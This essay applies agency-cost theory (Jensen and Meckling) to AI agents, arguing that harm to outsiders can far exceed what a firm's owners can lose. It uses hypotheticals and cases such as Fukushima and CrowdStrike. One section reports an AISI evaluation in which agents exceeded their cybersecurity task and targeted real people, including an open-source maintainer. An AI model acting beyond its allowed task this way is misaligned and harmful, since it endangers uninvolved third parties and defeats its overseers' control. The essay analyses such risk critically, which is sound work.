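# When an agent's harm to outsiders exceeds what the firm can lose: agency cost and loss of control

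## Principals, agents and the people outside the contract

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or an organization. A manager acts for a company's shareholders, a lawyer acts for a client, and the software that reorders a shop's stock acts for the shop. Here the principal is usually a firm's owners, and the agent may be a human being or an AI system. Economists have studied this arrangement for half a century, and they call what it costs the principal "agency cost". Writers on AI risk worry about "loss of control", a state in which nobody entitled to stop or correct an AI system can do so. In both cases an agent does something its principal did not want, but whether loss of control can be treated as agency cost on a larger scale depends on who bears the damage.

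A hypothetical firm supplies candles, tableware and flowers to hotels and wedding planners. The woman who owns all of it gives an AI purchasing agent access to the firm's bank account and tells it to keep the warehouse stocked as cheaply as it can.

The agent reorders 9,000 glass candle holders, though the firm can sell only 900. At $4 apiece, the surplus costs $32,400. The firm clears it for $12,400, so the owner loses $20,000. Nobody else is harmed, and the glassmaker benefits from the larger order.

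In a second version of the story, the agent gets the candle holders right, but while searching for cheaper roses it sends thousands of price queries a minute to the ordering system of a flower wholesaler with which the firm has never done business. The queries bring the system down in the week before Valentine's Day, the wholesaler's customers cannot place orders, and $2.5 million worth of flowers rots in the cold store.

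Mistakes like the candle holders are fairly common. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports a test in which Visa sent 22 AI agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. They succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two managed 82%. Many of the failures were purchases of the wrong product. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose agent bought 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list and could find no reason for doing so. Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money over time, and the steepest drop came when the model bought metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

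The flower wholesaler also has real, though milder, counterparts. The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026) described small shops that found their goods listed on Amazon without having asked for it. An experimental AI tool had copied their listings, sometimes wrongly, and Amazon then bought from the shops on its customers' behalf. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business in Virginia, had to deal with people who had received the wrong Christmas presents and wanted refunds. When she called Amazon, a representative suggested she open a seller account and pay $39 a month for support. Amazon said that sellers could opt out and that it had received positive feedback.

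### What delegation costs the principal

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of agency cost. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to make decisions.

Lawyers use "principal" and "agent" more narrowly than economists do. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that, in American common law, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. The economic idea covers more situations, and an AI system fits it more easily because it doesn't require software to be capable of consent. Kolt treats the alignment problem, the challenge of building AI agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely, as a principal–agent problem in the economic sense.

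Jensen and Meckling first argue that an agent may not do what is best for the principal because the agent pays for only part of what it wastes. A manager who owns the whole firm spends a dollar of the firm's money on thicker carpets only if they are worth a dollar to her. If she sells 5% of the shares, each dollar of carpet costs her 95 cents, so she will buy somewhat more carpet than before. A manager with a smaller stake also has less reason to go to the trouble of finding profitable new ventures, which Jensen and Meckling think is probably a more important problem.

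Principals know this and take precautions, which cost money. Jensen and Meckling therefore count three things as agency cost: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. The party-supply firm can illustrate each, with all sums in today's money and covering the firm's whole life.

Monitoring is the principal's spending to observe and restrain the agent. Jensen and Meckling use the word broadly to include budgets, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspection. The owner spends $30,000 on a part-time clerk who reads through the agent's orders. A good record of an agent's conduct does not by itself prevent bad purchases. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, complains that Google's payment protocol for AI agents does not help when the agent buys something its user never approved.

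Bonding is spending by the agent to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. A human manager might pay for an outside audit of the accounts, or accept a contract that limits what she may decide alone. An AI agent has no money of its own, but its supplier can pay for bonding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's scheme to AI agents and classifies constraints built into the agent as bonding. Suppose the supplier spends $8,000 to build in a limit of $40,000 on any single order, and adds the $8,000 to its price. The limit also rules out one bargain that would have earned the firm $2,000. Jensen and Meckling count such forgone opportunities as a cost of bonding, so the total cost is $10,000.

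Residual loss is what the principal still loses, after all this, because the agent's decisions differ from those best for her. Here it is the $20,000 spent on candle holders. The $36,000 order was under the limit, and the clerk took it for a routine restocking.

Unlike the manager with her carpets, the purchasing agent had nothing to gain from candle holders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that an AI agent can cause residual loss without any conflict of interest. Its example is an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes customers' complaints unresolved. The agent followed its instruction, but the instruction was a poor statement of what the principal wanted. An agent may also act on information the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page that she would have distrusted.

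The three sums total $60,000. If the firm would be worth $1,000,000 with a perfectly obedient agent that needed no watching, it is actually worth $940,000. Jensen and Meckling call the higher figure V*. In the simplest version of their model, which has no monitoring or bonding, the gap between V* and the firm's actual value is residual loss. When they add monitoring and bonding, the gap is the total agency cost.

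They note that no actual owner can achieve V*, because it assumes perfect obedience at no cost. An owner who dismissed the clerk would save $30,000 but might well lose more than that on candle holders. So a firm worth less than V* is not necessarily badly run, and V* is useful mainly as a benchmark.

### Those who can charge for a risk and those who cannot

The $60,000 leaves out the flower wholesaler's loss, which is an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision and whom nobody compensates. If the firm paid the wholesaler the full $2.5 million, the firm would bear the loss and there would be no externality. Whether a firm must pay for what its agent does to strangers depends on vicarious liability, a principal's legal duty to answer for an agent's wrongs even when the principal is not at fault. Roberts notes that for AI agents it is still unclear who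 should bear liability for rogue purchases or fraud. For now, we assume that a court orders the firm to pay.

The firm does not have $2.5 million, and the court normally cannot take the difference from the owner's house and savings. Under limited liability, shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, whatever the firm owes, so the owner's shares may become worthless but she does not have to cover the rest of the debt.

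Jensen and Meckling argue that limited liability "merely shifts" risk to creditors, who have lent the firm money or supplied it on credit. Creditors know about limited liability before they lend, so they can ask for something in return. Suppose a bank can earn 4% on a safe loan and thinks there is one chance in twenty that the party-supply firm will fail within the year and repay nothing. The bank will want about 9.5% interest on a loan of $100,000. It would then collect $109,500 nineteen times in twenty and nothing otherwise, for an average of about $104,000, the same as from the safe loan.

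A bank will refuse to lend if the terms are bad enough. Jensen and Meckling observe that nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in $10,000, because the entrepreneur would have every reason to gamble, keeping most of the winnings while the lenders bore most of the losses. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, says that contract creditors can insist on payment in advance for the added risk of default, though he also argues that shareholders still gain something at the creditors' expense. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, point out that creditors accept a smaller return than shareholders because shareholders lose their money first.

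People who buy shares protect themselves too, as Jensen and Meckling prove in a small theorem. Suppose the sole owner and manager of a firm worth $1,000,000 sells 40% of it and stays on as manager. Buyers expect the firm's value to fall to $940,000 because she will now bear only 60 cents of every dollar she wastes. They therefore pay $376,000, which is 40% of $940,000, rather than $400,000. Her remaining 60% is worth $564,000, so she has $940,000 in total and bears the whole $60,000 loss. The new shareholders lose nothing because the price they paid already accounted for the fall in value.

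The flower wholesaler had no such opportunity. It did not know that the firm existed, so it could not have asked for a fee, insisted on a slower rate of queries, or refused to deal with the purchasing agent. It is an outsider, meaning someone harmed by the firm's activity who has no contract with the firm in which the risk could be priced. A pedestrian hit by a delivery van is an outsider in the same sense, as is a family living downstream of a chemical works.

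Easterbrook and Fischel, like many lawyers, speak of "involuntary creditors", because the firm owes the wholesaler money once a court has awarded damages. The phrase is accurate, but it gives the wholesaler the same name as a party that chose to extend credit, though their positions before the accident were quite different. It is clearer to use "creditor" only for someone who made that choice, and to keep calling the wholesaler an outsider after the judgment.

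Some cases fall between the two. Burzio sold goods to Amazon's customers under a contract of sale, but she was an outsider to the risk that hurt her, because she had no agreement with Amazon about the listings and no way to charge for the chance that they would be wrong.

Outsiders hardly appear in the theory behind the term agency cost. Jensen and Meckling treat the firm as a set of contracts with workers, suppliers, customers and lenders, and they say it makes little or no sense to distinguish what is inside the firm from what is outside it. That simplification is reasonable for their purpose of explaining how firms divide their financing between shares and debt, because everyone who matters to that question has a contract with the firm. It leaves out the flower wholesaler, who has none.

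### Four quantities

Comparing the owner's loss with everyone else's requires two figures for the firm's value and two for the harm it does. The figures for the firm's value are from before the accident at the wholesaler's.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| V* | First-best firm value: what the firm would be worth if the agent served the owners perfectly and control cost nothing | $1,000,000 |
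| V | What the firm is worth in fact | $940,000 |
| H | Harm: the total damage done to outsiders | $2,500,000 |
| A | Reachable assets: what courts can actually collect from the firm | $500,000 |

V* minus V is the agency cost, $60,000.

A is smaller than V in the example because a good part of the $940,000 comes from expected hotel orders, which would be lost if the firm closed. A court can seize and sell only the stock, the vans and the money in the bank. Borrowing can reduce A further. If the bank had taken the vans as security for its loan, it would have first claim on them. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that American law puts secured lenders ahead of people with a claim for wrongful injury, who share what is left with the firm's unsecured creditors.

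When H is larger than A, at least H minus A of the harm goes uncompensated, which here is $2,000,000. The shortfall can be larger, since A is only the most that a court could collect. The wholesaler may never find out where the queries came from, or may settle for less than the firm could pay.

In the example, a single badly behaved purchasing program causes harm of more than twice what the firm would have been worth under a flawless agent. How much can an owner lose through an agent, and how much can everyone else lose?

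## Why an owner cannot lose more than the firm is worth

The owner of the party-supply firm can lose at most $1,000,000 through the purchasing agent, however badly it behaves. This is V*, the firm's value under a perfect agent.

1. Measured in firm value, delegation costs her V* minus V. The gap includes what she spends on monitoring and bonding as well as the residual loss, so a limit on the gap is also a limit on the residual loss.
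2. V cannot fall below zero for her. Under limited liability her shares may become worthless, but a share cannot be worth less than nothing.
3. If V is at least zero, V* minus V is at most V*.

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, describes much the same limit in legal terms, saying that owners can be liable for no more than the capital they choose to put into a firm. American law has no general rule that a firm must hold a minimum of capital or buy liability insurance, so owners largely decide for themselves how much they stand to lose. The legal limit differs a little from V* because firms can grow. An owner who put in $200,000 and built a firm that would be worth $1,000,000 can lose the full $1,000,000.

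The three steps rely on some assumptions:

- The law limits the owner's liability, and she did not commit the wrong herself. A shareholder who drives the firm's van into a pedestrian owes damages like any other driver.
- She has not promised to pay the firm's debts, and she puts in no more money after things go wrong.
- V* and V describe the same business on the same date. If the firm's prospects double before the disaster, V* doubles too, and she has more to lose than she had at the start.
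- The firm has no lenders. If it has, the ceiling of V* applies to her and the lenders together, and her own is lower.
- Only her stake in this firm counts. The measure leaves out her health, her freedom and any shares she holds in other companies, including companies that the firm may harm.

### One firm, three disasters

Suppose a company supplies an AI agent that controls the switches on electricity grids. V* is $100 million, and so are the company's reachable assets, because everything it owns is cash or patents that a court could sell. It has no debts and no insurance. The agent mistakenly cuts off the power, and a court orders the company to pay for all the harm.

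The harm might be $100 million if one city loses power for a day, $1 billion if a region loses it for several days, or $100 billion if much of a country loses it for weeks.

| Harm to outsiders (H) | Borne by the owners | Borne by everyone else | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $0 | 100% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | 10% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $99.9 billion | 0.1% |

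The two middle columns add up to H in every row, because the $100 million the owners lose is the same $100 million the outsiders receive as compensation. Adding the owners' loss to the full $1 billion would give $1.1 billion and count the compensation twice.

"Everyone else" means mainly the people who lost power. LoPucki observes that limited liability moves costs to victims and to government. A government that pays for emergency shelters or repairs takes over part of the loss, as does a victim's own insurer, but neither changes the amounts in the owners' column.

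In practice the total usually exceeds H, because closing a firm destroys some of its value. If the wholesaler's claim closes the party-supply firm, the owner ends up $1,000,000 below V* and the wholesaler has $2,000,000 of uncompensated harm. Of that $3,000,000, $2,500,000 comes from the flowers, $440,000 from the lost hotel business, which no court could have sold, and $60,000 from the earlier agency cost.

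Lawyers' and trustees' fees also reduce what victims receive. Jensen and Meckling cite a study by Warner of 11 railroad bankruptcies between 1930 and 1955, in which these fees averaged 2.5% of the railroad's value three years before bankruptcy. At that rate, the grid company's victims would receive $97.5 million.

### Owners who can lose more

Partners in a general partnership have no limited liability, so they must pay the firm's debts with their own property if the firm cannot. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, when each investor is liable for the whole debt, wealthy investors are likely to bear all of a judgment because they are the ones worth suing. A partner who owns a tenth of the business but has most of the partners' personal wealth can therefore lose many times what her share was worth.

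Lloyd's of London shows how much owners can lose without limited liability. Individual members of this insurance market, called Names, backed its policies with everything they owned, while professional managing agents ran the business for them. HMRC, the British tax authority, says in its manual page *Introduction to Lloyd's* that an unprecedented run of losses came in the late 1980s, and that members went to court alleging negligence and fraud by managing agents and others. Many of the losses came from old policies that covered asbestos and pollution. Eisenhammer, in *Equitas day*, put the losses since 1988 at more than £9 billion. Spread evenly over the 34,000 Names in 1988, this would be more than £260,000 each.

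Names who had stopped underwriting years before still owed money on policies from their active years. In 1996 Lloyd's moved the old policies into a new company, Equitas, and asked the Names for a last premium. For some, this came on top of all the funds they had already committed. HMRC records that most accepted the settlement. According to Equitas, the Names remained liable under British law for the business of 1992 and earlier until June 30, 2009.

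Their losses had a ceiling too, though a much higher one. Hansmann and Kraakman write that unlimited liability only moves the limit to the point where the owner goes bankrupt personally. The most a Name or a general partner can lose is her stake in the business plus everything else she owns. Lloyd's has since let individual Names convert to limited liability and has admitted companies as members.

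A parent company that owns a subsidiary is a shareholder, and the ordinary ceiling on losses protects it like any other shareholder. If the grid company's parent has guaranteed $400 million of its obligations, the parent can lose $500 million. But parents give guarantees to those who ask for them, usually banks or large customers, and the people who will lose power are not in a position to ask. LoPucki describes large businesses that instead put dangerous operations into subsidiaries with little capital, take out the profits as dividends, and abandon the subsidiaries if the danger materializes.

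Claimants can sometimes recover money that has left the firm. Hansmann and Kraakman note that American state law generally keeps shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for a fixed period, commonly three to five years. Their liability is limited to their share of the company's undistributed assets or what they received when it closed, so claimants can recover money that was in the firm but not the shareholders' other savings. Many hazards, such as a slow poison, come to light after the period ends.

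Owners may also put in new capital after a disaster. If the grid company's owners add $50 million to keep it running and it fails anyway, they have lost $150 million in total. But nobody could have forced them to add the $50 million. They added it because they thought the rescued firm would be worth more than that, and the most they could lose by doing so was another $50 million. When trading losses have exceeded a firm's whole capital, its shareholders have been free to refuse to put in more.

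A government is harder to fit into this scheme. Jensen and Meckling say that the agency problem exists in government bodies as much as in firms, but a government has no shares or market value, so V* is undefined for it. It can also raise taxes to keep paying long after a company would have closed. If a ministry's AI agent wrongly stops a million pensions, the victims are citizens, the people the ministry acts for. The principal's loss and the harm to the public are then largely the same, except for any harm done abroad.

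Some owners lose more than money. A court may send an owner to prison, or she may be among those killed when her company's plant explodes. Stevenson reports in the New Zealand Herald that as many as 500 Lloyd's Names went bankrupt and at least 15 killed themselves.

Non-financial losses matter because Jensen and Meckling define residual loss by the principal's welfare, though they measure it by the fall in the firm's value. The two are about equal for a shareholder with only money at stake, but V* does not limit the loss of welfare for an owner who may die.

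The owner's loss of welfare can also be smaller than the fall in the firm's value. Suppose the owner who sold 40% of her firm wastes $60,000 on carpets for her office. The firm's value falls by $60,000, but if the carpets are worth $45,000 to her, she is only $15,000 worse off. Jensen and Meckling call the $60,000 the gross agency cost and the $15,000 the net agency cost. The ceiling of V* applies to the fall in firm value, which is what "the owner's loss" means from here on.

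### Where the owner's self-interest stops working

Jensen and Meckling think owners will hold agency costs down without any outside pressure. Under their theorem about share sales, an owner who raises money from other investors bears all of the resulting agency cost. She therefore gains from every reduction in that cost, and she will raise the money only if it is worth more to her than the cost.

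The same reasoning applies to the candle holders. Suppose a second check on large orders would have saved the $20,000. If the check costs $12,000, the owner should buy it, and if it costs $25,000, she should accept an occasional oversized order. No regulator needs to make this choice for her, because she pays for either the check or the mistake.

This applies even to precautions that lenders want. A bank may ask for detailed accounts to monitor the firm. If the bank has to compile them itself, it will charge for the work through the terms of the loan. The owner already has most of the figures, so it is cheaper for her to supply the accounts and pay an auditor to confirm them. Jensen and Meckling expect her to do so voluntarily.

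"Theory of the Firm" compares perfectly obedient agents to free iron ore. A world with either would be richer, but nobody calls the actual world inefficient for lacking them.

All of this assumes that the person who decides bears the cost. In the blackout, that is true only for the first $100 million of harm, and only if a court makes the company pay. The grid company's owners are therefore as badly off after a $100 million blackout as after a $100 billion one.

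Suppose that handing the switches to the AI agent saves the company $5 million in engineers' wages but creates a 1% chance of a $10 billion blackout. For the owners, a 1% chance of losing $100 million costs $1 million on average, so they come out $4 million ahead. For everyone else, a 1% chance of bearing the other $9.9 billion costs $99 million on average, which leaves society as a whole $95 million worse off. Hansmann and Kraakman make the general point that under limited liability, a very risky company can be worth owning even when its value to society is negative. For the same reason, the owners have less incentive to pay for precautions.

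Limited liability can be worthwhile even when it "merely shifts" risk to lenders, as Jensen and Meckling explain with the example of General Motors. If its shareholders had to cover the company's debts, each would want to keep track of what the company owed and how rich the other shareholders were. It may well be cheaper for the company to pay lenders a higher interest rate to carry the risk.

Jensen and Meckling's efficiency argument still holds because the higher interest gives the owners a reason to keep the risk small. The grid company makes no such payment to the households it may leave without heating.

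Jensen and Meckling also argued that critics who thought the corporation inefficient, even if they could show that a feasible alternative would do better, would still have to explain why it had not replaced the corporate form. This reply has some force when the complaint concerns lenders or minority shareholders, because they can take their money elsewhere. The explanation is easy to find for harm to outsiders, since the people who choose the corporate form are not the ones who suffer the harm. LoPucki adds that American states adopted limited liability to attract businesses or to avoid losing them, before liability for wrongful injury expanded in the 1960s and 1970s.

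LoPucki also cites Michael Simkovic's estimate that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about 20% of American GDP, and thinks the true figure is probably much higher. The estimate includes risk as well as actual loss, so it is not a total of unpaid court judgments. LoPucki is also arguing for a change in the law, which is a reason for caution. But even a tenth of the estimate would be too large to ignore in the theory of the firm.

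Jensen and Meckling insisted that a firm is a legal fiction and that only individuals can gain or lose. Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, describes how, in the public debates of the late 1970s, they criticized politicians and activists for believing that one could impose costs on corporations without hurting individuals, especially stockholders. Jensen and Meckling were right that someone always bears the cost, but once a company has run out of assets, any further cost falls on someone other than its stockholders.

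### What the agent gains

The owner's loss is also different from the agent's gain. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, uses "agency rents" for the extra an agent can earn when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does, and "agency failure" for the principal getting less of what she wanted. Agency failure can happen even if the agent earns nothing extra.

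In the simplest cases, the manager gains almost as much as the firm loses. A manager who keeps 95% of her firm, for example, buys carpet only if each dollar the firm spends on it is worth at least 95 cents to her.

As her stake shrinks, the firm can lose more for each dollar she gains. If she owns 5% of the shares, she will spend a dollar of the firm's money on anything worth more than five cents to her, so the firm may lose up to twenty times what she gains. A manager with no shares has no financial reason to refuse a perk worth one cent to her that costs the firm a thousand dollars, unless she fears for her job.

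An agent can cause an accident without gaining anything from it. The purchasing agent got nothing from the candle holders, and the grid agent would get nothing from the blackout. Even when an agent does gain, the harm can be far larger than the gain. Suppose a human manager at the grid company accepts a $50,000 bribe to install faulty switches, which then cause a $1 billion blackout. The bribe is the manager's rent, while the owners lose $100 million and everyone else loses $900 million. These losses can exceed the rent because the blackout destroyed wealth rather than transferring it to the manager.

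Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, describe agency rents as economists' measure of what a principal loses when delegation fails, and they find this measure too narrow for AI risk. They argue that some of the outcomes people fear from AI are not rents, so a bad outcome doesn't imply that the agent's rents were high. An AI system could ruin its owners and many other people without becoming richer itself.

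## Why harm to outsiders has no such ceiling

The grid company was worth $100 million in all three blackouts, but the harm ranged from $100 million to $100 billion, depending on how many people lost power and for how long. The harm an agent can do depends on the people and property its actions can affect, while the firm's value depends on what customers pay, what the service costs to provide and how long the business is likely to last.

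A rough formula for the harm is H = N × f × L. N is the number of people or organizations within reach, f is the share of them whose defenses fail, and L is the average loss of those who are hurt. If the worst blackout reaches 50 million households, 80% of them have no backup power, and each of these loses $2,500, H is $100 billion. The formula does not include V*, which limits the owners' loss.

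### What a principal lends its agent

A program cannot order flowers or cut off electricity unless someone has connected it to other systems. An agent gets most of its ability to act from its principal, who gives it a name, legal standing, capital and power.

People are less careful with messages from a name they trust. The party-supply firm sends wedding guests a link to the seating plan, and with 300 weddings a year and 120 guests at each, it writes to 36,000 people a year. One day the purchasing agent copies a fraudulent link from a venue's website and sends it to all of them. The guests know the firm's name from the invitation, so they open a message that few would have opened from a stranger. If one in twenty loses $1,000, the harm is $1.8 million, almost twice V*. Because guests pay the firm nothing, it can write to a great many of them without being worth much.

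A firm's legal standing allows it to sign contracts, open accounts and hold permits, and its agent can use all of these. Say the firm paid a few hundred dollars for a permit to buy professional fireworks. The agent finds a bulk discount and orders three tons, to be stored in a warehouse beside a block of flats. The dealer would have refused a private customer but fills this order because the firm has a permit. If the warehouse catches fire, the harm depends on how many people live in the flats.

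*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) reports that taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and that many of the victims could not collect what courts had awarded them. Edward Shalala was permanently disabled in a 1992 accident. A jury awarded him $3.2 million, but he could not collect it and settled with the taxi company for $132,000, about 4% of the award. Each cab needs a city license called a medallion. A medallion was worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so much against it that little remained for anyone they injured.

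An agent can do harm with assets bought largely with other people's money. In a simplified example by Che and Spier, an entrepreneur borrows the full $300 he needs for a taxi medallion, which will bring in a further $200. The taxi then causes $1,000 of damage. The lender takes the medallion, the victim gets the $200, and $800 goes uncompensated. The entrepreneur loses only the $200 he had hoped to earn, though without the loan he could not have put a taxi on the street. Traders who use borrowed money can also lose more than their firm's whole capital.

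We use "power" to mean control over something that other people depend on or cannot resist. The grid company's switches are an example, since a household cannot change its supplier in the middle of a blackout. Market position can also give a company this kind of control. A company whose software checks prescriptions for most of a country's pharmacies may be worth only $50 million if pharmacies pay little for the software, but a mistake about a dose could reach millions of patients. A security contractor worth $5 million may employ 200 armed guards, and an agent that sends them to the wrong address can get people killed. Public office gives its holder powers that no company can buy, such as freezing a taxpayer's bank account.

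### What "unbounded" means

Che and Spier write that people and organizations have limited resources, while "the potential for causing harm is (arguably) boundless". This is not literally true, because a blackout cannot hurt more people than depend on the grid, and those people cannot lose more than they have. Victims' defenses reduce the harm further. For example, hospitals have generators, and some wedding guests know not to click on links.

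No multiple of V* limits H for all firms. Even if we pick ten thousand times V*, there can be a firm whose agent could do more harm than that. Each firm does have a largest possible H on a given day, but nobody can work it out from V*. Finding it requires knowing who is within the agent's reach and how well they can protect themselves.

H can change without changing V*, and V* can change without changing H. Suppose a rival offers the same grid software at a much lower price. The grid company has to match it, and V* falls from $100 million to $10 million. Its agent still controls the same switches, so the worst blackout still costs $100 billion, and the ratio of H to V* rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If instead every household bought a generator, H would fall and V* might not change.

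Firms whose agents can affect many outsiders tend to be worth more, because they often have more customers. But customers pay what the service is worth to them, or less if there is competition, and this price has no fixed relation to what outsiders would lose if the service went wrong.

### Copies and speed

With human agents, wages link reach to value. If a buyer costs the party-supply firm $50,000 a year, the owner will hire a hundred only if together they bring in more than $5 million, so a firm with a hundred buyers is usually fairly valuable.

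Copying an AI agent weakens this link. Suppose each of a hundred extra copies of the purchasing agent costs $500 a year to run and brings in $600. The owner should run them all. Her profit rises by only $10,000 a year, but she now has a hundred more agents contacting other people's computers. Her rivals can buy the same agent, so competition will probably pass much of that gain to customers.

Copies also tend to fail together. A hundred copies of one agent can all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas human buyers make different mistakes on different days and may notice each other's. The leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*), so a fault in one widely used model could affect a large number of people at once. Copying does not by itself make H larger than V*, because the companies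 behind these models may also be very valuable, but it removes one reason to expect H and V* to grow together.

Speed increases the harm done before anyone steps in. In an hour, a human buyer who checks one price a minute sends the flower wholesaler 60 queries, while an agent that checks 5,000 a minute sends 300,000. The firm gains little from the extra speed, because the roses still take two days to arrive.

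### An AI test that reached strangers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its cybersecurity exercise had gone beyond their task and targeted real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28, in 10 of the 122 runs covered by its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 acted against an open-source software project and its maintainer.

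The agent put the maintainer at risk, along with other people it tried to contact and GitHub, which hosts the project. Had the attempt succeeded, it could also have affected people who use the software. AISI (2026) confirmed in a follow-up that the people targeted had no part in the evaluation.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In the formula, N was well above zero. No harm resulted because the outsiders' defenses held, and the amount AISI itself could lose played no part in limiting it.

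AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the same connection let them reach strangers. It had also switched off some safety filters, and it says these conditions do not reflect how companies release such models to the public. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, but it does show that a principal can unknowingly give an agent much more reach than the task needs. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access.

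### Fukushima and the value of TEPCO

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant in Japan owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Fuel melted in three reactors, and explosions released radioactive material. According to the Reconstruction Agency's *Response Specific to the Nuclear Disaster*, the government set up evacuation and restricted zones in 12 municipalities, and about 27,000 people were still evacuees in March 2023.

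The agents here were human managers, who ran the plant for TEPCO's shareholders. People disagree about how much of the disaster was the managers' fault, but we can compare the sizes of the losses without settling that.

The stock market valued TEPCO at ¥3.5 trillion before the earthquake, according to Eco-Business' *Tokyo Electric investors may be wiped out after nuclear crisis*. By May 23, 2011, the shares had fallen by nearly 85% (AFP, *TEPCO shares down 9.26 percent after record loss*, 2011), so shareholders had lost about ¥3 trillion.

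The official figure closest to H comes from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Its *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (December 2023) put the expected bill at ¥15.4 trillion: ¥9.2 trillion for compensating victims, ¥4.0 trillion for decontamination and ¥2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil and waste. This is more than four times what the whole company had been worth to its shareholders, and about five times what they had lost by May 2011.

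The comparison is rough. The ¥3.5 trillion is the shares' actual value, and nobody can observe what they would have been worth under perfect managers. But perfect managers would have had to more than quadruple that value to match the ¥15.4 trillion. That figure leaves out most of the decontamination in the worst-affected zones, which the national government pays for directly. It also leaves out dismantling the plant, which is largely cleanup of TEPCO's own property. TEPCO's *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026) puts the cost of dismantling at about ¥5.4 trillion, though this may change as engineers learn more about removing the melted fuel.

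Independent estimates have been much higher. The government expected a total of ¥22 trillion in 2017, including the plant itself, but the Japan Center for Economic Research's *事故処理費用は 50 兆～70 兆円になる恐れ* (2017) estimated ¥50 trillion to ¥70 trillion over 40 years. The cost of such an accident can still be this uncertain six years later, but even the lowest of these estimates is far above the value of the shares.

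TEPCO itself is supposed to pay much more than ¥3.5 trillion. Adnkronos' *Biz Uncertainty to Remain at TEPCO after Possible N-Plant Restart* (2025) puts its share at about ¥16 trillion of a ¥23 trillion total. The shareholders of 2011 do not owe that money because they have limited liability, so the ceiling on owners' losses still holds.

TEPCO can pay because the government kept it in business. In May 2012, the cabinet approved a restructuring plan with ¥1 trillion of public funds (The Japan Times, 2012). METI explains that the state also issues bonds to a public body, which passes the money to TEPCO for compensation and cleanup. The state recovers the money over the following years from power companies' contributions and the national budget. TEPCO pays ¥500 billion a year toward compensation and decommissioning. At that rate, paying ¥16 trillion would take 32 years. The public body holds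 more than half the votes in the company. Much of the bill therefore falls on taxpayers, electricity customers and the earnings of a company that the public now controls.

### CrowdStrike and the limits in its contracts

A firm can also pay for very little of the harm it causes, even when the firm is worth more than that harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Customers had trusted the company to install such updates automatically.

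Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this. CrowdStrike's market value was more than $80 billion just before the outage, so it could have absorbed the whole $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's contracts protected it from having to pay for its customers' losses. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of that sum. Delta disputed this in court. Such a cap lowers what a customer can collect even when the firm has plenty of money, so A can be far below V for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy.

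Delta had signed the contract with CrowdStrike and could have bargained for a higher cap or bought from someone else, so it was not an outsider. Its stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and neither did patients whose hospitals had postponed their operations. The $5.4 billion estimate covers companies' losses and leaves out most of the losses to these passengers and patients.

CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on the day of the outage, but recovered within a year. The fall took roughly $9 billion off the company's value, more than Parametrix's estimate of the harm. Investors were presumably worried about losing customers as well as about lawsuits. The risk of losing customers gives a company some reason to be careful even when its contracts shield it from liability, especially when the people it harms also decide whether to buy again.

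### When the harm ruins the firm

Harm on the scale of a national blackout would ruin the firm as well, so its owners have a strong reason to prevent it. But as in the three blackouts, their loss stops growing once the firm is ruined.

TEPCO's shareholders had nearly reached that point by May 2011, when their shares were worth about ¥500 billion. The estimated cost of the accident kept rising for years. The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022) notes that in 2016 the government nearly doubled its estimate, from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion. The increase alone was about twenty times what the shareholders had left to lose in May 2011.

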